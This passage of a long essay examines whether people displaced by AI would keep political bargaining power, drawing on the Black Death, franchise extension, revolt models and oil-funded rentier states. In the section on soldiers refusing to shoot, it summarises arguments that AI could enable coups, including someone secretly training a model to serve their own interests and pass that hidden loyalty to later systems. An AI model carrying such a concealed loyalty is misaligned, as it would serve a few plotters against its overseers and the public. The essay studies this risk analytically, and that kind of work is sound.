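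Taxes on the highest incomes fell after governments stopped relying on mass armies. The top American income tax rate was 70% through most of the 1970s and 28% in 1988. According to another review of the book, EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, supporters of progressive taxes were increasingly on the defensive once memories of the wars had faded. But public pensions and health care, which had also grown after the wars, mostly continued to grow. Military need may have helped create these benefits, but something else has sustained them for half a century.

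### Why scarce workers did not always gain

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1346 and 1353. The surviving workers were needed more, but they did not gain everywhere. In England, real wages roughly doubled over the next century and serfdom slowly disappeared, although Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level. In much of eastern Europe, landlords and rulers tied peasants to the land and demanded more unpaid work from them.

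The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners have a strong motive to take away workers' freedom where land is plentiful and workers are few, because free workers can then demand almost everything they produce. Acemoglu (2020), in *Labor Coercion*, quotes Domar's prediction that free land and serfdom would tend to occur together. The historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that a shortage of workers alone couldn't explain serfdom, because western Europe had lost a similar share of its people and forced labour had declined there.

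Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how the same loss of people could either increase or reduce coercion. Labour scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes each worker more valuable to the lord and justifies spending more on force. It also improves what workers can earn elsewhere, which makes force more expensive or less effective. Which effect is stronger depends on whether workers have anywhere else to go.

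On a hypothetical estate, a worker needs ten bushels of grain a year to live. Before the plague, land is scarce, so he produces 18 bushels and will work for a wage of 11. After the plague, he farms more land and produces 30, and lords competing for workers have bid the wage for free workers up to 22. To hold him by force, the lord must spend four bushels on guards if every neighbouring lord returns runaways, but 15 if a nearby town takes them in.

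| | Worker produces | Lord keeps, paying a free wage | Lord keeps, using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague, no town | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| After the plague, no town | 30 | 8 | 16 |
| After the plague, town nearby | 30 | 8 | 5 |

Before the plague, the lord doesn't use force because free workers are cheap. After it, he enslaves workers unless they have somewhere to escape to, in which case he pays them.

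This fits the broad pattern, since western Europe had more and stronger towns. The timing fits less well, because Russia removed the last time limit on recovering runaway serfs in 1649, three centuries after the plague. By then the eastern landlords had many other reasons to want forced labour, including a profitable grain trade. Brenner put more weight on how well peasants could organise against their lords. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) provides a closer test from later plagues in the Baltic region. Scarce labour substantially increased coercion there, especially where peasants had fewer alternatives.

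Being needed therefore gives people bargaining power only if they can also refuse to work. This means workers fared worse in the past than a simple theory of dependence would imply. People replaced by machines would probably not have to fear serfdom, because nobody gains by forcing them to work. Their danger is closer to that of the Highlanders, whose landlords made it harder for them to leave in 1803 but paid for their passage forty years later, once they no longer needed their labour.

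### People who have claims but no jobs

Pensioners, children and many disabled people do little or no paid work today but have large claims on the rest of society. American Social Security alone paid about $1.5 trillion to some 68 million people in 2024. In an introduction to an essay by the policy analyst Matt Bruenig, the editor John Thomason points out that most Americans have no job at any given time.

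*Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) argues that governments already know how to provide for people whom AI puts out of work. Every capitalist economy has many people who can't work, own little capital and would get little or nothing from the market. Americans already move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig recommends unemployment benefits and universal programmes such as child allowances and health care, and says that taxes and more public ownership of capital can limit inequality. AI would increase the number of people who need such help, but it would also make the economy richer and the help easier to afford.

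Government support for the elderly is the best evidence against the view that the strong support only those who are useful to them. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and power, argues that states and companies invest in people because they get a return, and would stop once AI provided that return instead. That could explain spending on schools and perhaps some health care, but not a hip replacement for an 85-year-old. Governments in the United States spend considerably more on the average elderly person than on the average child, even counting schools. If they cared only about future output, they would favour children.

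A defender of The Intelligence Curse can reply that old people vote in large numbers, and that they have children and grandchildren with jobs who would have to support them without pensions. Most workers also expect to grow old, so a government that broke its promise to pay pensions would anger them too. Children have parents to defend their interests, and any worker could become disabled. On this account, people without jobs get bargaining power from people with jobs. They also live in countries that still need a large, healthy and fairly contented workforce.

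This explanation is hard to separate from plain decency in rich democracies, because almost everyone there who can't work has a vote or relatives who work. Nazi Germany offers a partial test. By August 1941 its officials had gassed about 70,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people, after years of propaganda about what it cost to feed them. The regime badly needed workers and soldiers at the time, but this did not protect people who could not work or fight. Protests by relatives and clergy probably helped to stop the gassings, because the government worried about wartime morale. But without a vote or a free press, the relatives did not have enough influence to stop staff from going on to kill patients with drugs and starvation.

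Under full automation, nobody would have working relatives, and the state would no longer need a workforce. Taxes would also come from owners instead of workers. A nurse can more easily accept taxes for pensions and unemployment benefits because she can expect to need them one day, but the owner of a thousand automated factories can't expect that. People would still have the vote, and Bruenig's programmes would depend on it much more than they do now.

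People living on these programmes would also depend on a single payer. Smith thought that commerce had freed ordinary people because a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers didn't have to obey any one of them, whereas a retainer had to obey the lord who fed him. Someone whose whole income came from the treasury would in some ways be more like the retainer. A legal right to the payment would make a large difference, but only while courts and officials enforced it against the government that paid their salaries.

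Bruenig doubts that a few AI companies will collect most of the country's income, because competition among hundreds of models, many of them free to run, keeps prices down. This is a reasonable point about profits, but cheap AI also makes it cheaper to replace workers, so the same competition could speed up their loss of bargaining power.

The best time to secure benefits that don't depend on work is probably now, while most voters still have jobs or relatives with jobs. But voters don't seem eager to ask for such benefits. In the Blue Rose Research polling that prompted Bruenig's essay, 54% of Americans wanted to deal with unemployment from AI by creating well-paid jobs, and 17% favoured direct income support.

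## Revolt, voting and automated repression

People without jobs could still defend their benefits by voting or by revolting. Fear of revolt seems to be one reason rich people let poor people vote in the first place.

### Why a promise of money was not enough

In the nineteenth century, most western European elites gave the vote to people who would predictably use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this to prevent revolutions that promises of money would not have stopped.

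Promises of money are hard to believe because the threat of revolt comes and goes. A slump or a lost war may bring crowds into the streets, and the elite can offer them generous payments that year. Once the crowds go home, the elite has no reason to keep paying. People can expect this, so they may reject the offer and revolt while they can. An offer of the vote is more convincing because it lets them set taxes in quiet years too.

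Suppose national income is 100 a year, of which the elite gets 60 and everyone else 40. A revolt would permanently destroy 30 of it and leave the rebels with the other 70. Taxes can move at most 40 from the elite to everyone else, because at higher rates the elite would put its capital to uses that the government can't tax. So in a dangerous year the elite can raise everyone else's income to at most 80. If one year in ten is dangerous, people who accept the payment can expect an average of only 44 a year afterwards, so they do better by revolting. With the vote they could have 80 every year and would have no reason to revolt. The elite would keep 20, whereas a revolt would leave it with nothing.

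If nine years in ten are dangerous, people can expect 76 a year without the vote, which is also more than they would get by revolting. The model therefore implies, oddly, that poor people who are always ready to revolt are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state decades before it had a real parliamentary government. They later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) commented on the correction, so it would be unwise to rely on the model's exact threshold.

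### When a revolt pays

In this model, people compare what they have now with what a revolt would leave them. If the elite's share of income is *s* and a revolt destroys a share *m*, the people have 1 − *s* now and would have 1 − *m* afterwards. They therefore gain from a revolt when *s* is greater than *m*, as in the example, where the elite gets 60% and a revolt destroys 30%.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. A simple extension, which isn't in their paper, gives revolt a probability of success *p* and leaves failed rebels with nothing. Revolt then raises the rebels' expected income when *p*(1 − *m*) is greater than 1 − *s*. The table shows how likely success must be if a revolt destroys 30% of income.

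| Elite's share of income | What everyone else has now | Revolt pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 86% |
| 60% | 40% | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% | 7% |

If automation raised the elite's share of income to 95%, people would have a much stronger motive to revolt, because they would have so little to lose. With a 90% chance of success, they could expect 63% of income from a revolt, compared with the 5% they already have. But if automated police and soldiers cut that chance to 5%, people could expect only 3.5% and would be better off not revolting.

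The same formula gives the smallest payment that would prevent a revolt in a single year. If a revolt had a 90% chance of success, the elite would have to hand over 58% of national income. At 10% the payment would fall to 2%, and at 5% to nothing. Even 2% could be a lot of money in an economy many times larger than today's, but it would be at the elite's discretion and would stop if the chance of success fell a little further.

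These numbers probably make revolt look too attractive. The model treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone, whereas a family that lives comfortably on its 5% has good reason not to risk death or prison for more. But people sometimes revolt out of anger when the odds are terrible. Those who can't win may still be able to cut power lines or burn warehouses, and owners might pay something to avoid that. The threat is less convincing if everyone knows that carrying it out would leave the rebels worse off.

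### Riots and reform in Britain

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform in 1831, as saying he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread Grey and made other errors in presenting the evidence. A politician's speech would be weak evidence in any case, because politicians may say whatever helps a bill pass.

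The location of the riots is a better test. In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work, and set fire to barns and haystacks. These became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on the threatening letters. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compares the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the seats that supporters of reform won there in the 1831 election, when only about 344,000 people in those constituencies could vote. Voters who had experienced the violence at first hand were more likely to choose reformers. Reform would require these voters to share their power, so the result is decent evidence that disorder persuaded some of them.

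Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied how members of Parliament voted on 22 March 1831, when the reform bill survived in the Commons by a single vote. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. Some members also voted for the bill out of political expedience, especially if their county stood to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside had none.

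The Swing rioters themselves got very little. Courts sent hundreds of them to Australia, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to men with property. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, such a partial reform can't commit anyone to redistribution, because the poor are still a minority of voters. The Whig governments of the 1830s made revolt less necessary, but they also made it harder by requiring many towns to set up police forces.

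The reform of 1867 fits the model much better. It followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. A Conservative government passed it and lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson take this as evidence that the party wasn't simply looking for votes, though a failed attempt to win votes would also have ended in defeat. In 1870 about 40% of ten-year-olds were in school, and by 1900 all of them were. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War would have raised them under almost any political system.

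### Evidence from Russia and Africa

*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tests the model's odder implication in Russia. In 1864 the tsar's government created elected district assemblies, called zemstvos, and decided how many seats the peasants would get in each. The study compares those seats with the frequency of peasant unrest in the decade before. Because the records of unrest are unreliable, and something else could have affected both unrest and representation, the study relies on differences in unrest that go back to two older conditions, how common serfdom had been and how divided the district was by religion.

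Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that Russian peasants got less representation where unrest had been more frequent. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model and contradicts many other theories of why institutions change. But the pattern of redistribution in later years doesn't fit the model's explanation, which is that elites grant representation to commit themselves to future redistribution.

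Evidence from Africa gives some support to Aidt and Franck's side of the argument. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* summarises research on riots that followed droughts, which are useful to study because governments don't cause droughts. The riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought can also weaken a government by cutting its revenue, so it is hard to be sure that the riots caused the whole increase.

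### What the vote is worth without a threat behind it

Some groups have won the vote without a threat of revolution. British suffragettes smashed windows and planted bombs, but they were never close to overthrowing the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changed attitudes. They add that it did not greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist it. This precedent is only mildly encouraging for people who live off a fully automated economy. Their votes would decide how nearly all income is distributed, so the elite would have more reason to resist.

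Voting doesn't reliably make a society more equal, either. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy has ambiguous effects on after-tax inequality. Inequality tends to rise after democratisation in countries where land ownership was already very unequal. One possible reason is that large landowners can still buy influence over parties and officials after they lose their monopoly on voting.

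Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that an elite can't take the vote back. France doesn't fit this assumption well. The revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, but a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in a coup the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen but think that excluding people becomes risky for the elite once those people have the vote and parties to represent them. Much of the risk comes from strikes and riots, and from the possibility that the army will side with the people who have lost their vote. Under full automation, strikes would do the elite almost no harm, so whether it could take the vote back would depend largely on the army.

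### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

A ruler can't put down a large revolt alone. He needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and some of them will have friends or parents in the crowd. Each soldier also has to guess what the others will do. A soldier who disobeys alone may be shot, but if half the regiment disobeys, it is hard to find anyone to punish them, and those who kept shooting may stand trial under the next government. Obedience can therefore collapse fast. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next morning. Much of the garrison soon joined them, and the tsar abdicated three days later. Germany's old elite conceded full democracy in 1918–1919 while army units were in revolt.

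Rulers who worry that soldiers will disobey recruit from a favoured minority or bring in regiments from distant provinces, and governments with oil money can pay their soldiers well. One refusal seldom stops these rulers. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership removed him, and the army went in under other officers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. Seizing power or keeping it illegally has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people who command the machines may not need anyone else.

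Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways for this to happen. A head of state could have AI systems built to obey him personally and replace officers and civil servants with them. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and the model could pass this loyalty on to later systems it helps build, including military ones. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks and design weapons. In each case the AI does what the plotters intend. The danger comes from human ambition, so it would remain even if engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient.

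However, it may be possible to build machines that refuse such orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to put the law above its commander's orders and to refuse to help with a coup. A robot that did this reliably would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The outcome depends on who writes the robot's instructions, who can change them, and whether anyone outside the chain of command can check them. A general who can install new software overnight has less to fear from a robot's refusal than the tsar had from his garrison's.

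Automated forces would also need technicians for a while to repair drones and keep data centres running, and those technicians could refuse to work. Rebels would have AI too, and perhaps cheap drones, which could raise their chance of success. But a government can use AI surveillance to find organisers before a crowd forms, and it will usually have far more computing power than its opponents. On balance, automation seems likely to lower *p*, especially once machines can maintain other machines.

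### Whether voters will act in time

Borretti's essay predicts that states will seize the machines. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has replied that voters will react while they still hold power. This is a serious problem for any argument that jumps straight to full automation, because voters who lose their jobs, or whose children can't find work, can change the government long before the last job disappears.

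*Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper about how societies should manage the far future, argues that free markets, with democratic governments to correct their failures, can manage later upheavals as they have past ones. As evidence, it cites Karl Marx, who saw wages under pressure and power collecting in a few hands, assumed that this would continue, and wrongly predicted a crisis that capitalism couldn't survive. Today wages are far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people share political power.

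Marx underestimated how far these societies would adapt. But the workers of that period could strike, and governments came to need millions of them as soldiers. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, societies adapted partly because the elite feared the revolution that Marx predicted. The precedent is good evidence that people with bargaining power can obtain reform, but we can infer little from it about people who have none.

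*Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, a LessWrong post published on 29 November (frmsaul, 2026), argues that a country can have only two of inequality, democracy and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. In frmsaul's account, most voters in liberal democracies dislike inequality but put up with it because they believe it brings growth. Elites have to keep persuading them to accept low taxes on capital gains and inheritance, partly by giving ordinary people a stake through measures such as mortgage subsidies and pension accounts invested in shares. Once AI does all the work and decides where to invest all the capital, inequality no longer adds to growth, and frmsaul expects voters to notice immediately and vote against it.

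The economic half of this argument resembles McGuire and Olson's point that a majority taxes more lightly when it earns market income. That half seems right for an economy that runs entirely without human investors. It is less clearly right for the years before that, when higher taxes might still discourage people from paying for new data centres. Owners could keep claiming that taxes discourage investment for some time after this had stopped being true. Voters may also tolerate inequality because they think the rich deserve their money, and that belief would take time to change.

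The choice is an old one. Kenworthy (2026), in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, quotes the American judge Louis Brandeis as saying in 1933 that a country can't have both democracy and wealth concentrated in the hands of a few. The United States has had a good deal of both since then, which frmsaul would explain by growth. Kenworthy also quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought in 1935 that there were basically two solutions, to extend democracy to the economy or to abolish it in politics.

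frmsaul expects voters to make the choice, but owners have a say in it too. If a vote could cost them nearly everything they have, they gain a strong reason to weaken elections, and wealth gives them some means of doing it. Acemoglu fears the loss of democracy more than the loss of inequality. In an interview with Fortune (2026) in February, he warned that American democracy would not survive if the country continued to destroy jobs and increase inequality.

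Which of them is right may depend on whether machines replace workers or soldiers first. If offices and factories automate while armies still consist of people, the elite's share of income might reach 80% while a revolt still has an even chance of success. In the formula above, with a revolt still destroying 30% of income, people could then expect 35% from revolting, compared with the 20% they already have. The elite would have good reason to respect an election that went against it. Voters could use this period to demand something that would last after the threat of revolt was gone, as the vote was supposed to in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform did something similar in South Korea and Taiwan. The families who received land kept earning from it after the danger of revolution passed, and both countries stayed fairly equal and didn't democratise until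 much later.

If the army automates before people lose their jobs, they may not notice that a revolt would now be likely to fail. With the elite's share at 40% and a 5% chance of success, revolting would give them an expected 3.5% of income instead of the 60% they already have, and nobody with a decent job would consider it. Voters would have to restrict automated forces before those forces had harmed them, while generals warned that rival countries were building the same weapons. If voters waited until automation had taken their jobs as well, they could still elect a government that promised to restore their incomes, but whether it took office would depend on who controlled the automated forces.

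## Governments that do not depend on their citizens' taxes

A government whose police and soldiers were machines would still need money to run them. Most governments now get the bulk of their money by taxing people who work, and many political scientists think this helps explain why ordinary people have any say in politics. People are much easier to tax when they report their income honestly and keep working, so they can ask for something in return. A government with enough income from other sources doesn't have to make that deal.

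### Why taxpayers got a say

Charles I of England tried to govern without his taxpayers' consent. From 1629 he ruled for eleven years without a Parliament, living on customs duties and old royal levies, which he extended as far as he could. When the Scots rebelled, he couldn't pay for an army to fight them, so he had to call Parliament in 1640. In 1641 it abolished the levies and the special court that had punished his critics.

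Parliament mainly represented men of property, who had the money the king needed. Most labourers did not get the vote until more than two centuries later. A ruler's need for taxes gives bargaining power to the people who pay them, and for much of history they were a small part of the population.

Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and raises $80 billion of it by taxing wages. If angry taxpayers could cut that revenue by a quarter, by hiding income or working less, the government would lose $20 billion, so it should be willing to make concessions worth up to that much. If it instead gets $80 billion from oil and only $20 billion from wages, the same resistance would cost it $5 billion. Under full automation there are no wages to tax, so this resistance would cost the government nothing.

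Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people's work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a state help produce this income, while most only spend or distribute it.

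Ross collects several explanations of how this income keeps rulers in power. Rulers can tax lightly, so people have less reason to ask where the money goes. They can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and keep business owners and associations dependent on the state. They can also pay for more soldiers and police. John Waterbury doubted the tax explanation. He noted that heavy taxation in the Middle East had often led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but saw little sign that it led to demands for democracy. Peasants who revolt against taxes probably want lower taxes, and without something like a parliament they have no way to trade taxes for a say in government.

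### Two arguments that AI income would work like oil income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI that can do people's jobs would turn rich countries into something like rentier states. They think AI resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and governments would control it. Governments would get their revenue by taxing those companies and the firms that use their AI, and so would have less reason to invest in their people.

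Drago and Laine suggest a rising share of government revenue from corporate taxes as a warning sign. That share averaged 11.5% in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect the curse to take hold as the corporate tax share approaches those oil shares. They also expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate people for the time afterwards, and until then rulers still need people to work on the rigs and in the ministries.

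Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over institutions without anyone being greedy or even noticing. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. But institutions also serve people because they can't function without them, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more, though it is hard to see because it has always been there. Besides taxpayers and soldiers, a state needs officials, who use some judgement in applying rules. Each ministry that replaces its staff with AI may have good reasons, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival country.

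The result could look like good government for a long time, with less crime and corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and voters might struggle to follow either process. If voters tried to use the state to protect their economic position, companies that had grown rich by replacing their labour could spend the money on lobbying against them.

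*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. This is a weakness because mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, for example if voters blocked new data centres or companies lost so many customers that they stopped investing.

### What oil did to democracy

Ross tested the oil argument using data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of national output. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD and the country's democracy score five years earlier. A country as dependent on these exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where they came to about 45% of output, would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. The effect also appeared outside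 the Middle East. Metal exports had a similar effect but food exports did not, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of its earnings go into private hands.

The harm was greatest in poor countries. In the model, an oil field that earns $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000. Ross found no visible harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

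The evidence that taxes explain oil's effect on democracy is much weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits became more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the effect of oil by only 17%. The link also weakened quickly when Ross used taxes from two or three years earlier. His measure combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so it can't show whether it matters that the taxpayers are ordinary people. A government funded by taxes on AI firms' profits would count as one that taxes heavily, and the model would predict more democracy there.

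Comparing countries was also a problem, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Ross notes in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when the model compared each country only with itself. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800. They found only eight where democracy declined as resource income grew. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern.

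*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy began around 1980. In 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept contracts that gave governments more. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with oil became democracies about as often as those without. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with oil, and five times as often as those producing at least $500 worth per person.

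Andersen and Ross also object that many of Haber and Menaldo's tests have no control group. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy. A test that looks only at oil producers could therefore miss any effect oil had in slowing democratization.

Haber and Menaldo had proposed such controls in their 2007 draft, including Colombia as a control for Venezuela. Both countries were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela struck oil in 1917, and both returned to elected government in 1958. Their draft wrongly dates Colombia's first oil to 1977. Colombia was already exporting some in the 1920s, but Venezuela had far more. The comparison is still decent evidence that oil did little harm before nationalisation, which also fits Andersen and Ross's account.

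Andersen and Ross are convincing about the timing but less so about the cause, and they say they can't prove it was nationalisation. Oil prices rose enormously in the same decade, so governments would have become richer even with their old share. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the effect is assumed to start in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, but if it is assumed to start in 1984, the fall is 4.7 points.

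Researchers still disagree about whether there is a general resource curse. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think the field may have moved further from a consensus. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus, but they do see substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) study Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019 and looked like an obvious candidate for the curse. They attribute its recent democratic decline to ethnic division and winner-take-all elections, not to oil. It is still early, but this fits the general finding that oil keeps dictators in office more reliably than it brings down democracies.

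### When the prize gets large enough

*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) provides some of the best evidence on democracies. It measures windfalls by changes in the price of each country's main export, a price few governments can influence. Windfalls had no effect on politics in democracies and almost none in firmly established dictatorships. In less secure dictatorships, they led to more autocratic rule.

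Their explanation is that resource income makes office more valuable and also pays for staying in it. In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, a ruler who spends *B* billion dollars on bribing voters or jailing opponents loses office with probability 0.5 × *e*^(−0.1*B*). He spends more as long as each extra dollar raises the amount he can expect to keep by more than a dollar.

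| What staying in office is worth to the ruler | What he spends on staying | His chance of losing office |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | nothing | 50% |
| $20 billion | nothing | 50% |
| $40 billion | $7 billion | 25% |
| $200 billion | $23 billion | 5% |

Doubling the prize from $10 billion to $20 billion doesn't change the ruler's behaviour, because the ruler still does best by holding a fair contest. Above $20 billion, the ruler starts to cheat. A democracy could therefore be unharmed by many small windfalls and still fail when a very large one arrives. If AI produced most of a country's income and the government controlled that income, the prize would be far larger than any in the oil data.

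Caselli and Tesei suggest that Norway can tolerate a bigger prize for holding office because politicians who lose an election there can earn a good living outside politics. A minister who expects to join a law firm has much less to fear from defeat. Full automation would eliminate that job along with everyone else's, so defeated politicians would have to live on savings or a pension that their opponents might control.

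### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Norway struck oil in 1969. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that monitored the government. The state invested much of its oil income in a public wealth fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, when the essays came out.

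Equatorial Guinea had none of this. Its first president after independence from Spain in 1968 killed or drove out a large part of the population, and his nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in 1979. Obiang was still in power when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s. A US Senate investigation in 2004 found that the government, its officials and their families had kept between $400 million and $700 million at a single bank in Washington. In 2010, 109 of every thousand children still died young, a higher rate than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

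The institutions that existed before the oil explain much of this difference, since they determined who received the money. They don't explain Oman, which the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. But in Oman child mortality fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats with oil build welfare states when they fear revolt, and Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a revolt.

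Drago and Laine reply, much as Acemoglu and Robinson would, that a ruler can withdraw such benefits once the danger has passed. Qaboos had defeated the rebels by the mid-1970s but kept the benefits. He may have feared another revolt, since he quickly promised 50,000 new jobs when protests broke out in 2011. Oman's welfare state offers some reassurance to people who can't vote, but it would offer less if machines could put down the next rebellion.

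Norway is also a weaker precedent than it looks. About 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it has never stopped taxing its people's work or conscripting them. Alaska comes closer to the rentier model because it has no income tax and pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. It is still a democracy, but it belongs to a country that taxes incomes heavily. Neither case shows what good institutions would do after a government stopped needing its people.

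### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil states still need a great deal of human labour, but much of it can come from foreigners, who make up more than nine tenths of Qatar's workforce. The government depends on these workers collectively but can deport any one of them, so they have won few rights. Qatari citizens live very comfortably, although the economy needs their work much less. This counts against the view that rulers provide only for people who are useful to them. But the citizens are cheap to support because they are only about a tenth of the population, and many have relatives in the government. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI would also be citizens, but there would be far more of them to support.

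Oil states also buy protection from abroad. Moroccan soldiers guarded Obiang for years, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991. While in exile, when he needed both his people's loyalty and foreign help, Kuwait's emir had promised to bring back the parliament he had dissolved in 1986, and he held elections in 1992. In 2024 a later emir suspended parliament again. A country with its own automated factories and army would need less loyalty from its people and less foreign help, so its people would have fewer chances to make demands.

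AI income may well appear first in existing democracies where private companies own the technology, and both conditions are somewhat reassuring. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource booms helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. In Andersen and Ross's data, the anti-democratic effect begins only after governments took the income from private firms. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, cited in Haber and Menaldo's 2007 draft, argue that oil helps democracy where the industry is privately owned.

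Private ownership would leave the government dependent on taxpayers, but there could be very few of them. Corporate taxes brought in only about 11% of American federal revenue in 2024. If a handful of AI companies came to provide most of that revenue, they could threaten to build their next data centres elsewhere, and the government would have to bargain with them much as Charles I had to bargain with landowners. Other people would gain only where their interests happened to match the companies'. The government could escape these demands by nationalising the companies, as the oil states did with oil companies in the 1970s, but then it would keep the income and have no taxpayers to answer to.

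## What families kept after revolution and defeat

The oil companies that lost their fields in the 1970s were mostly foreign, and their staff could go home. A revolution usually takes property from people who live in the country, and most of them stay. Their children have to grow up and make a living under the new government. How well those children do is evidence about what a rich family has besides property.

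A family's property, its rank and its class's control of government can be lost separately. A family can lose its estate and still keep its rank, meaning its children end up better educated and better paid than most people. Its class can permanently lose control of government while individual families do well, or regain control without recovering its property. Keeping an estate doesn't guarantee keeping rank either, since Britain's aristocrats still had most of their estates when industrialists overtook them in wealth.

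### The sons of American slaveholders

In 1860 about half of all wealth in the American South consisted of enslaved people. 21% of white households owned any, and fewer than one in 200 owned more than fifty. By the end of 1865 some four million enslaved people had become free, and outside Washington, D.C., their former owners got no compensation. Among white Southern households, wealth at the 90th percentile was 75% lower in 1870 than in 1860, and median wealth was 38% lower.

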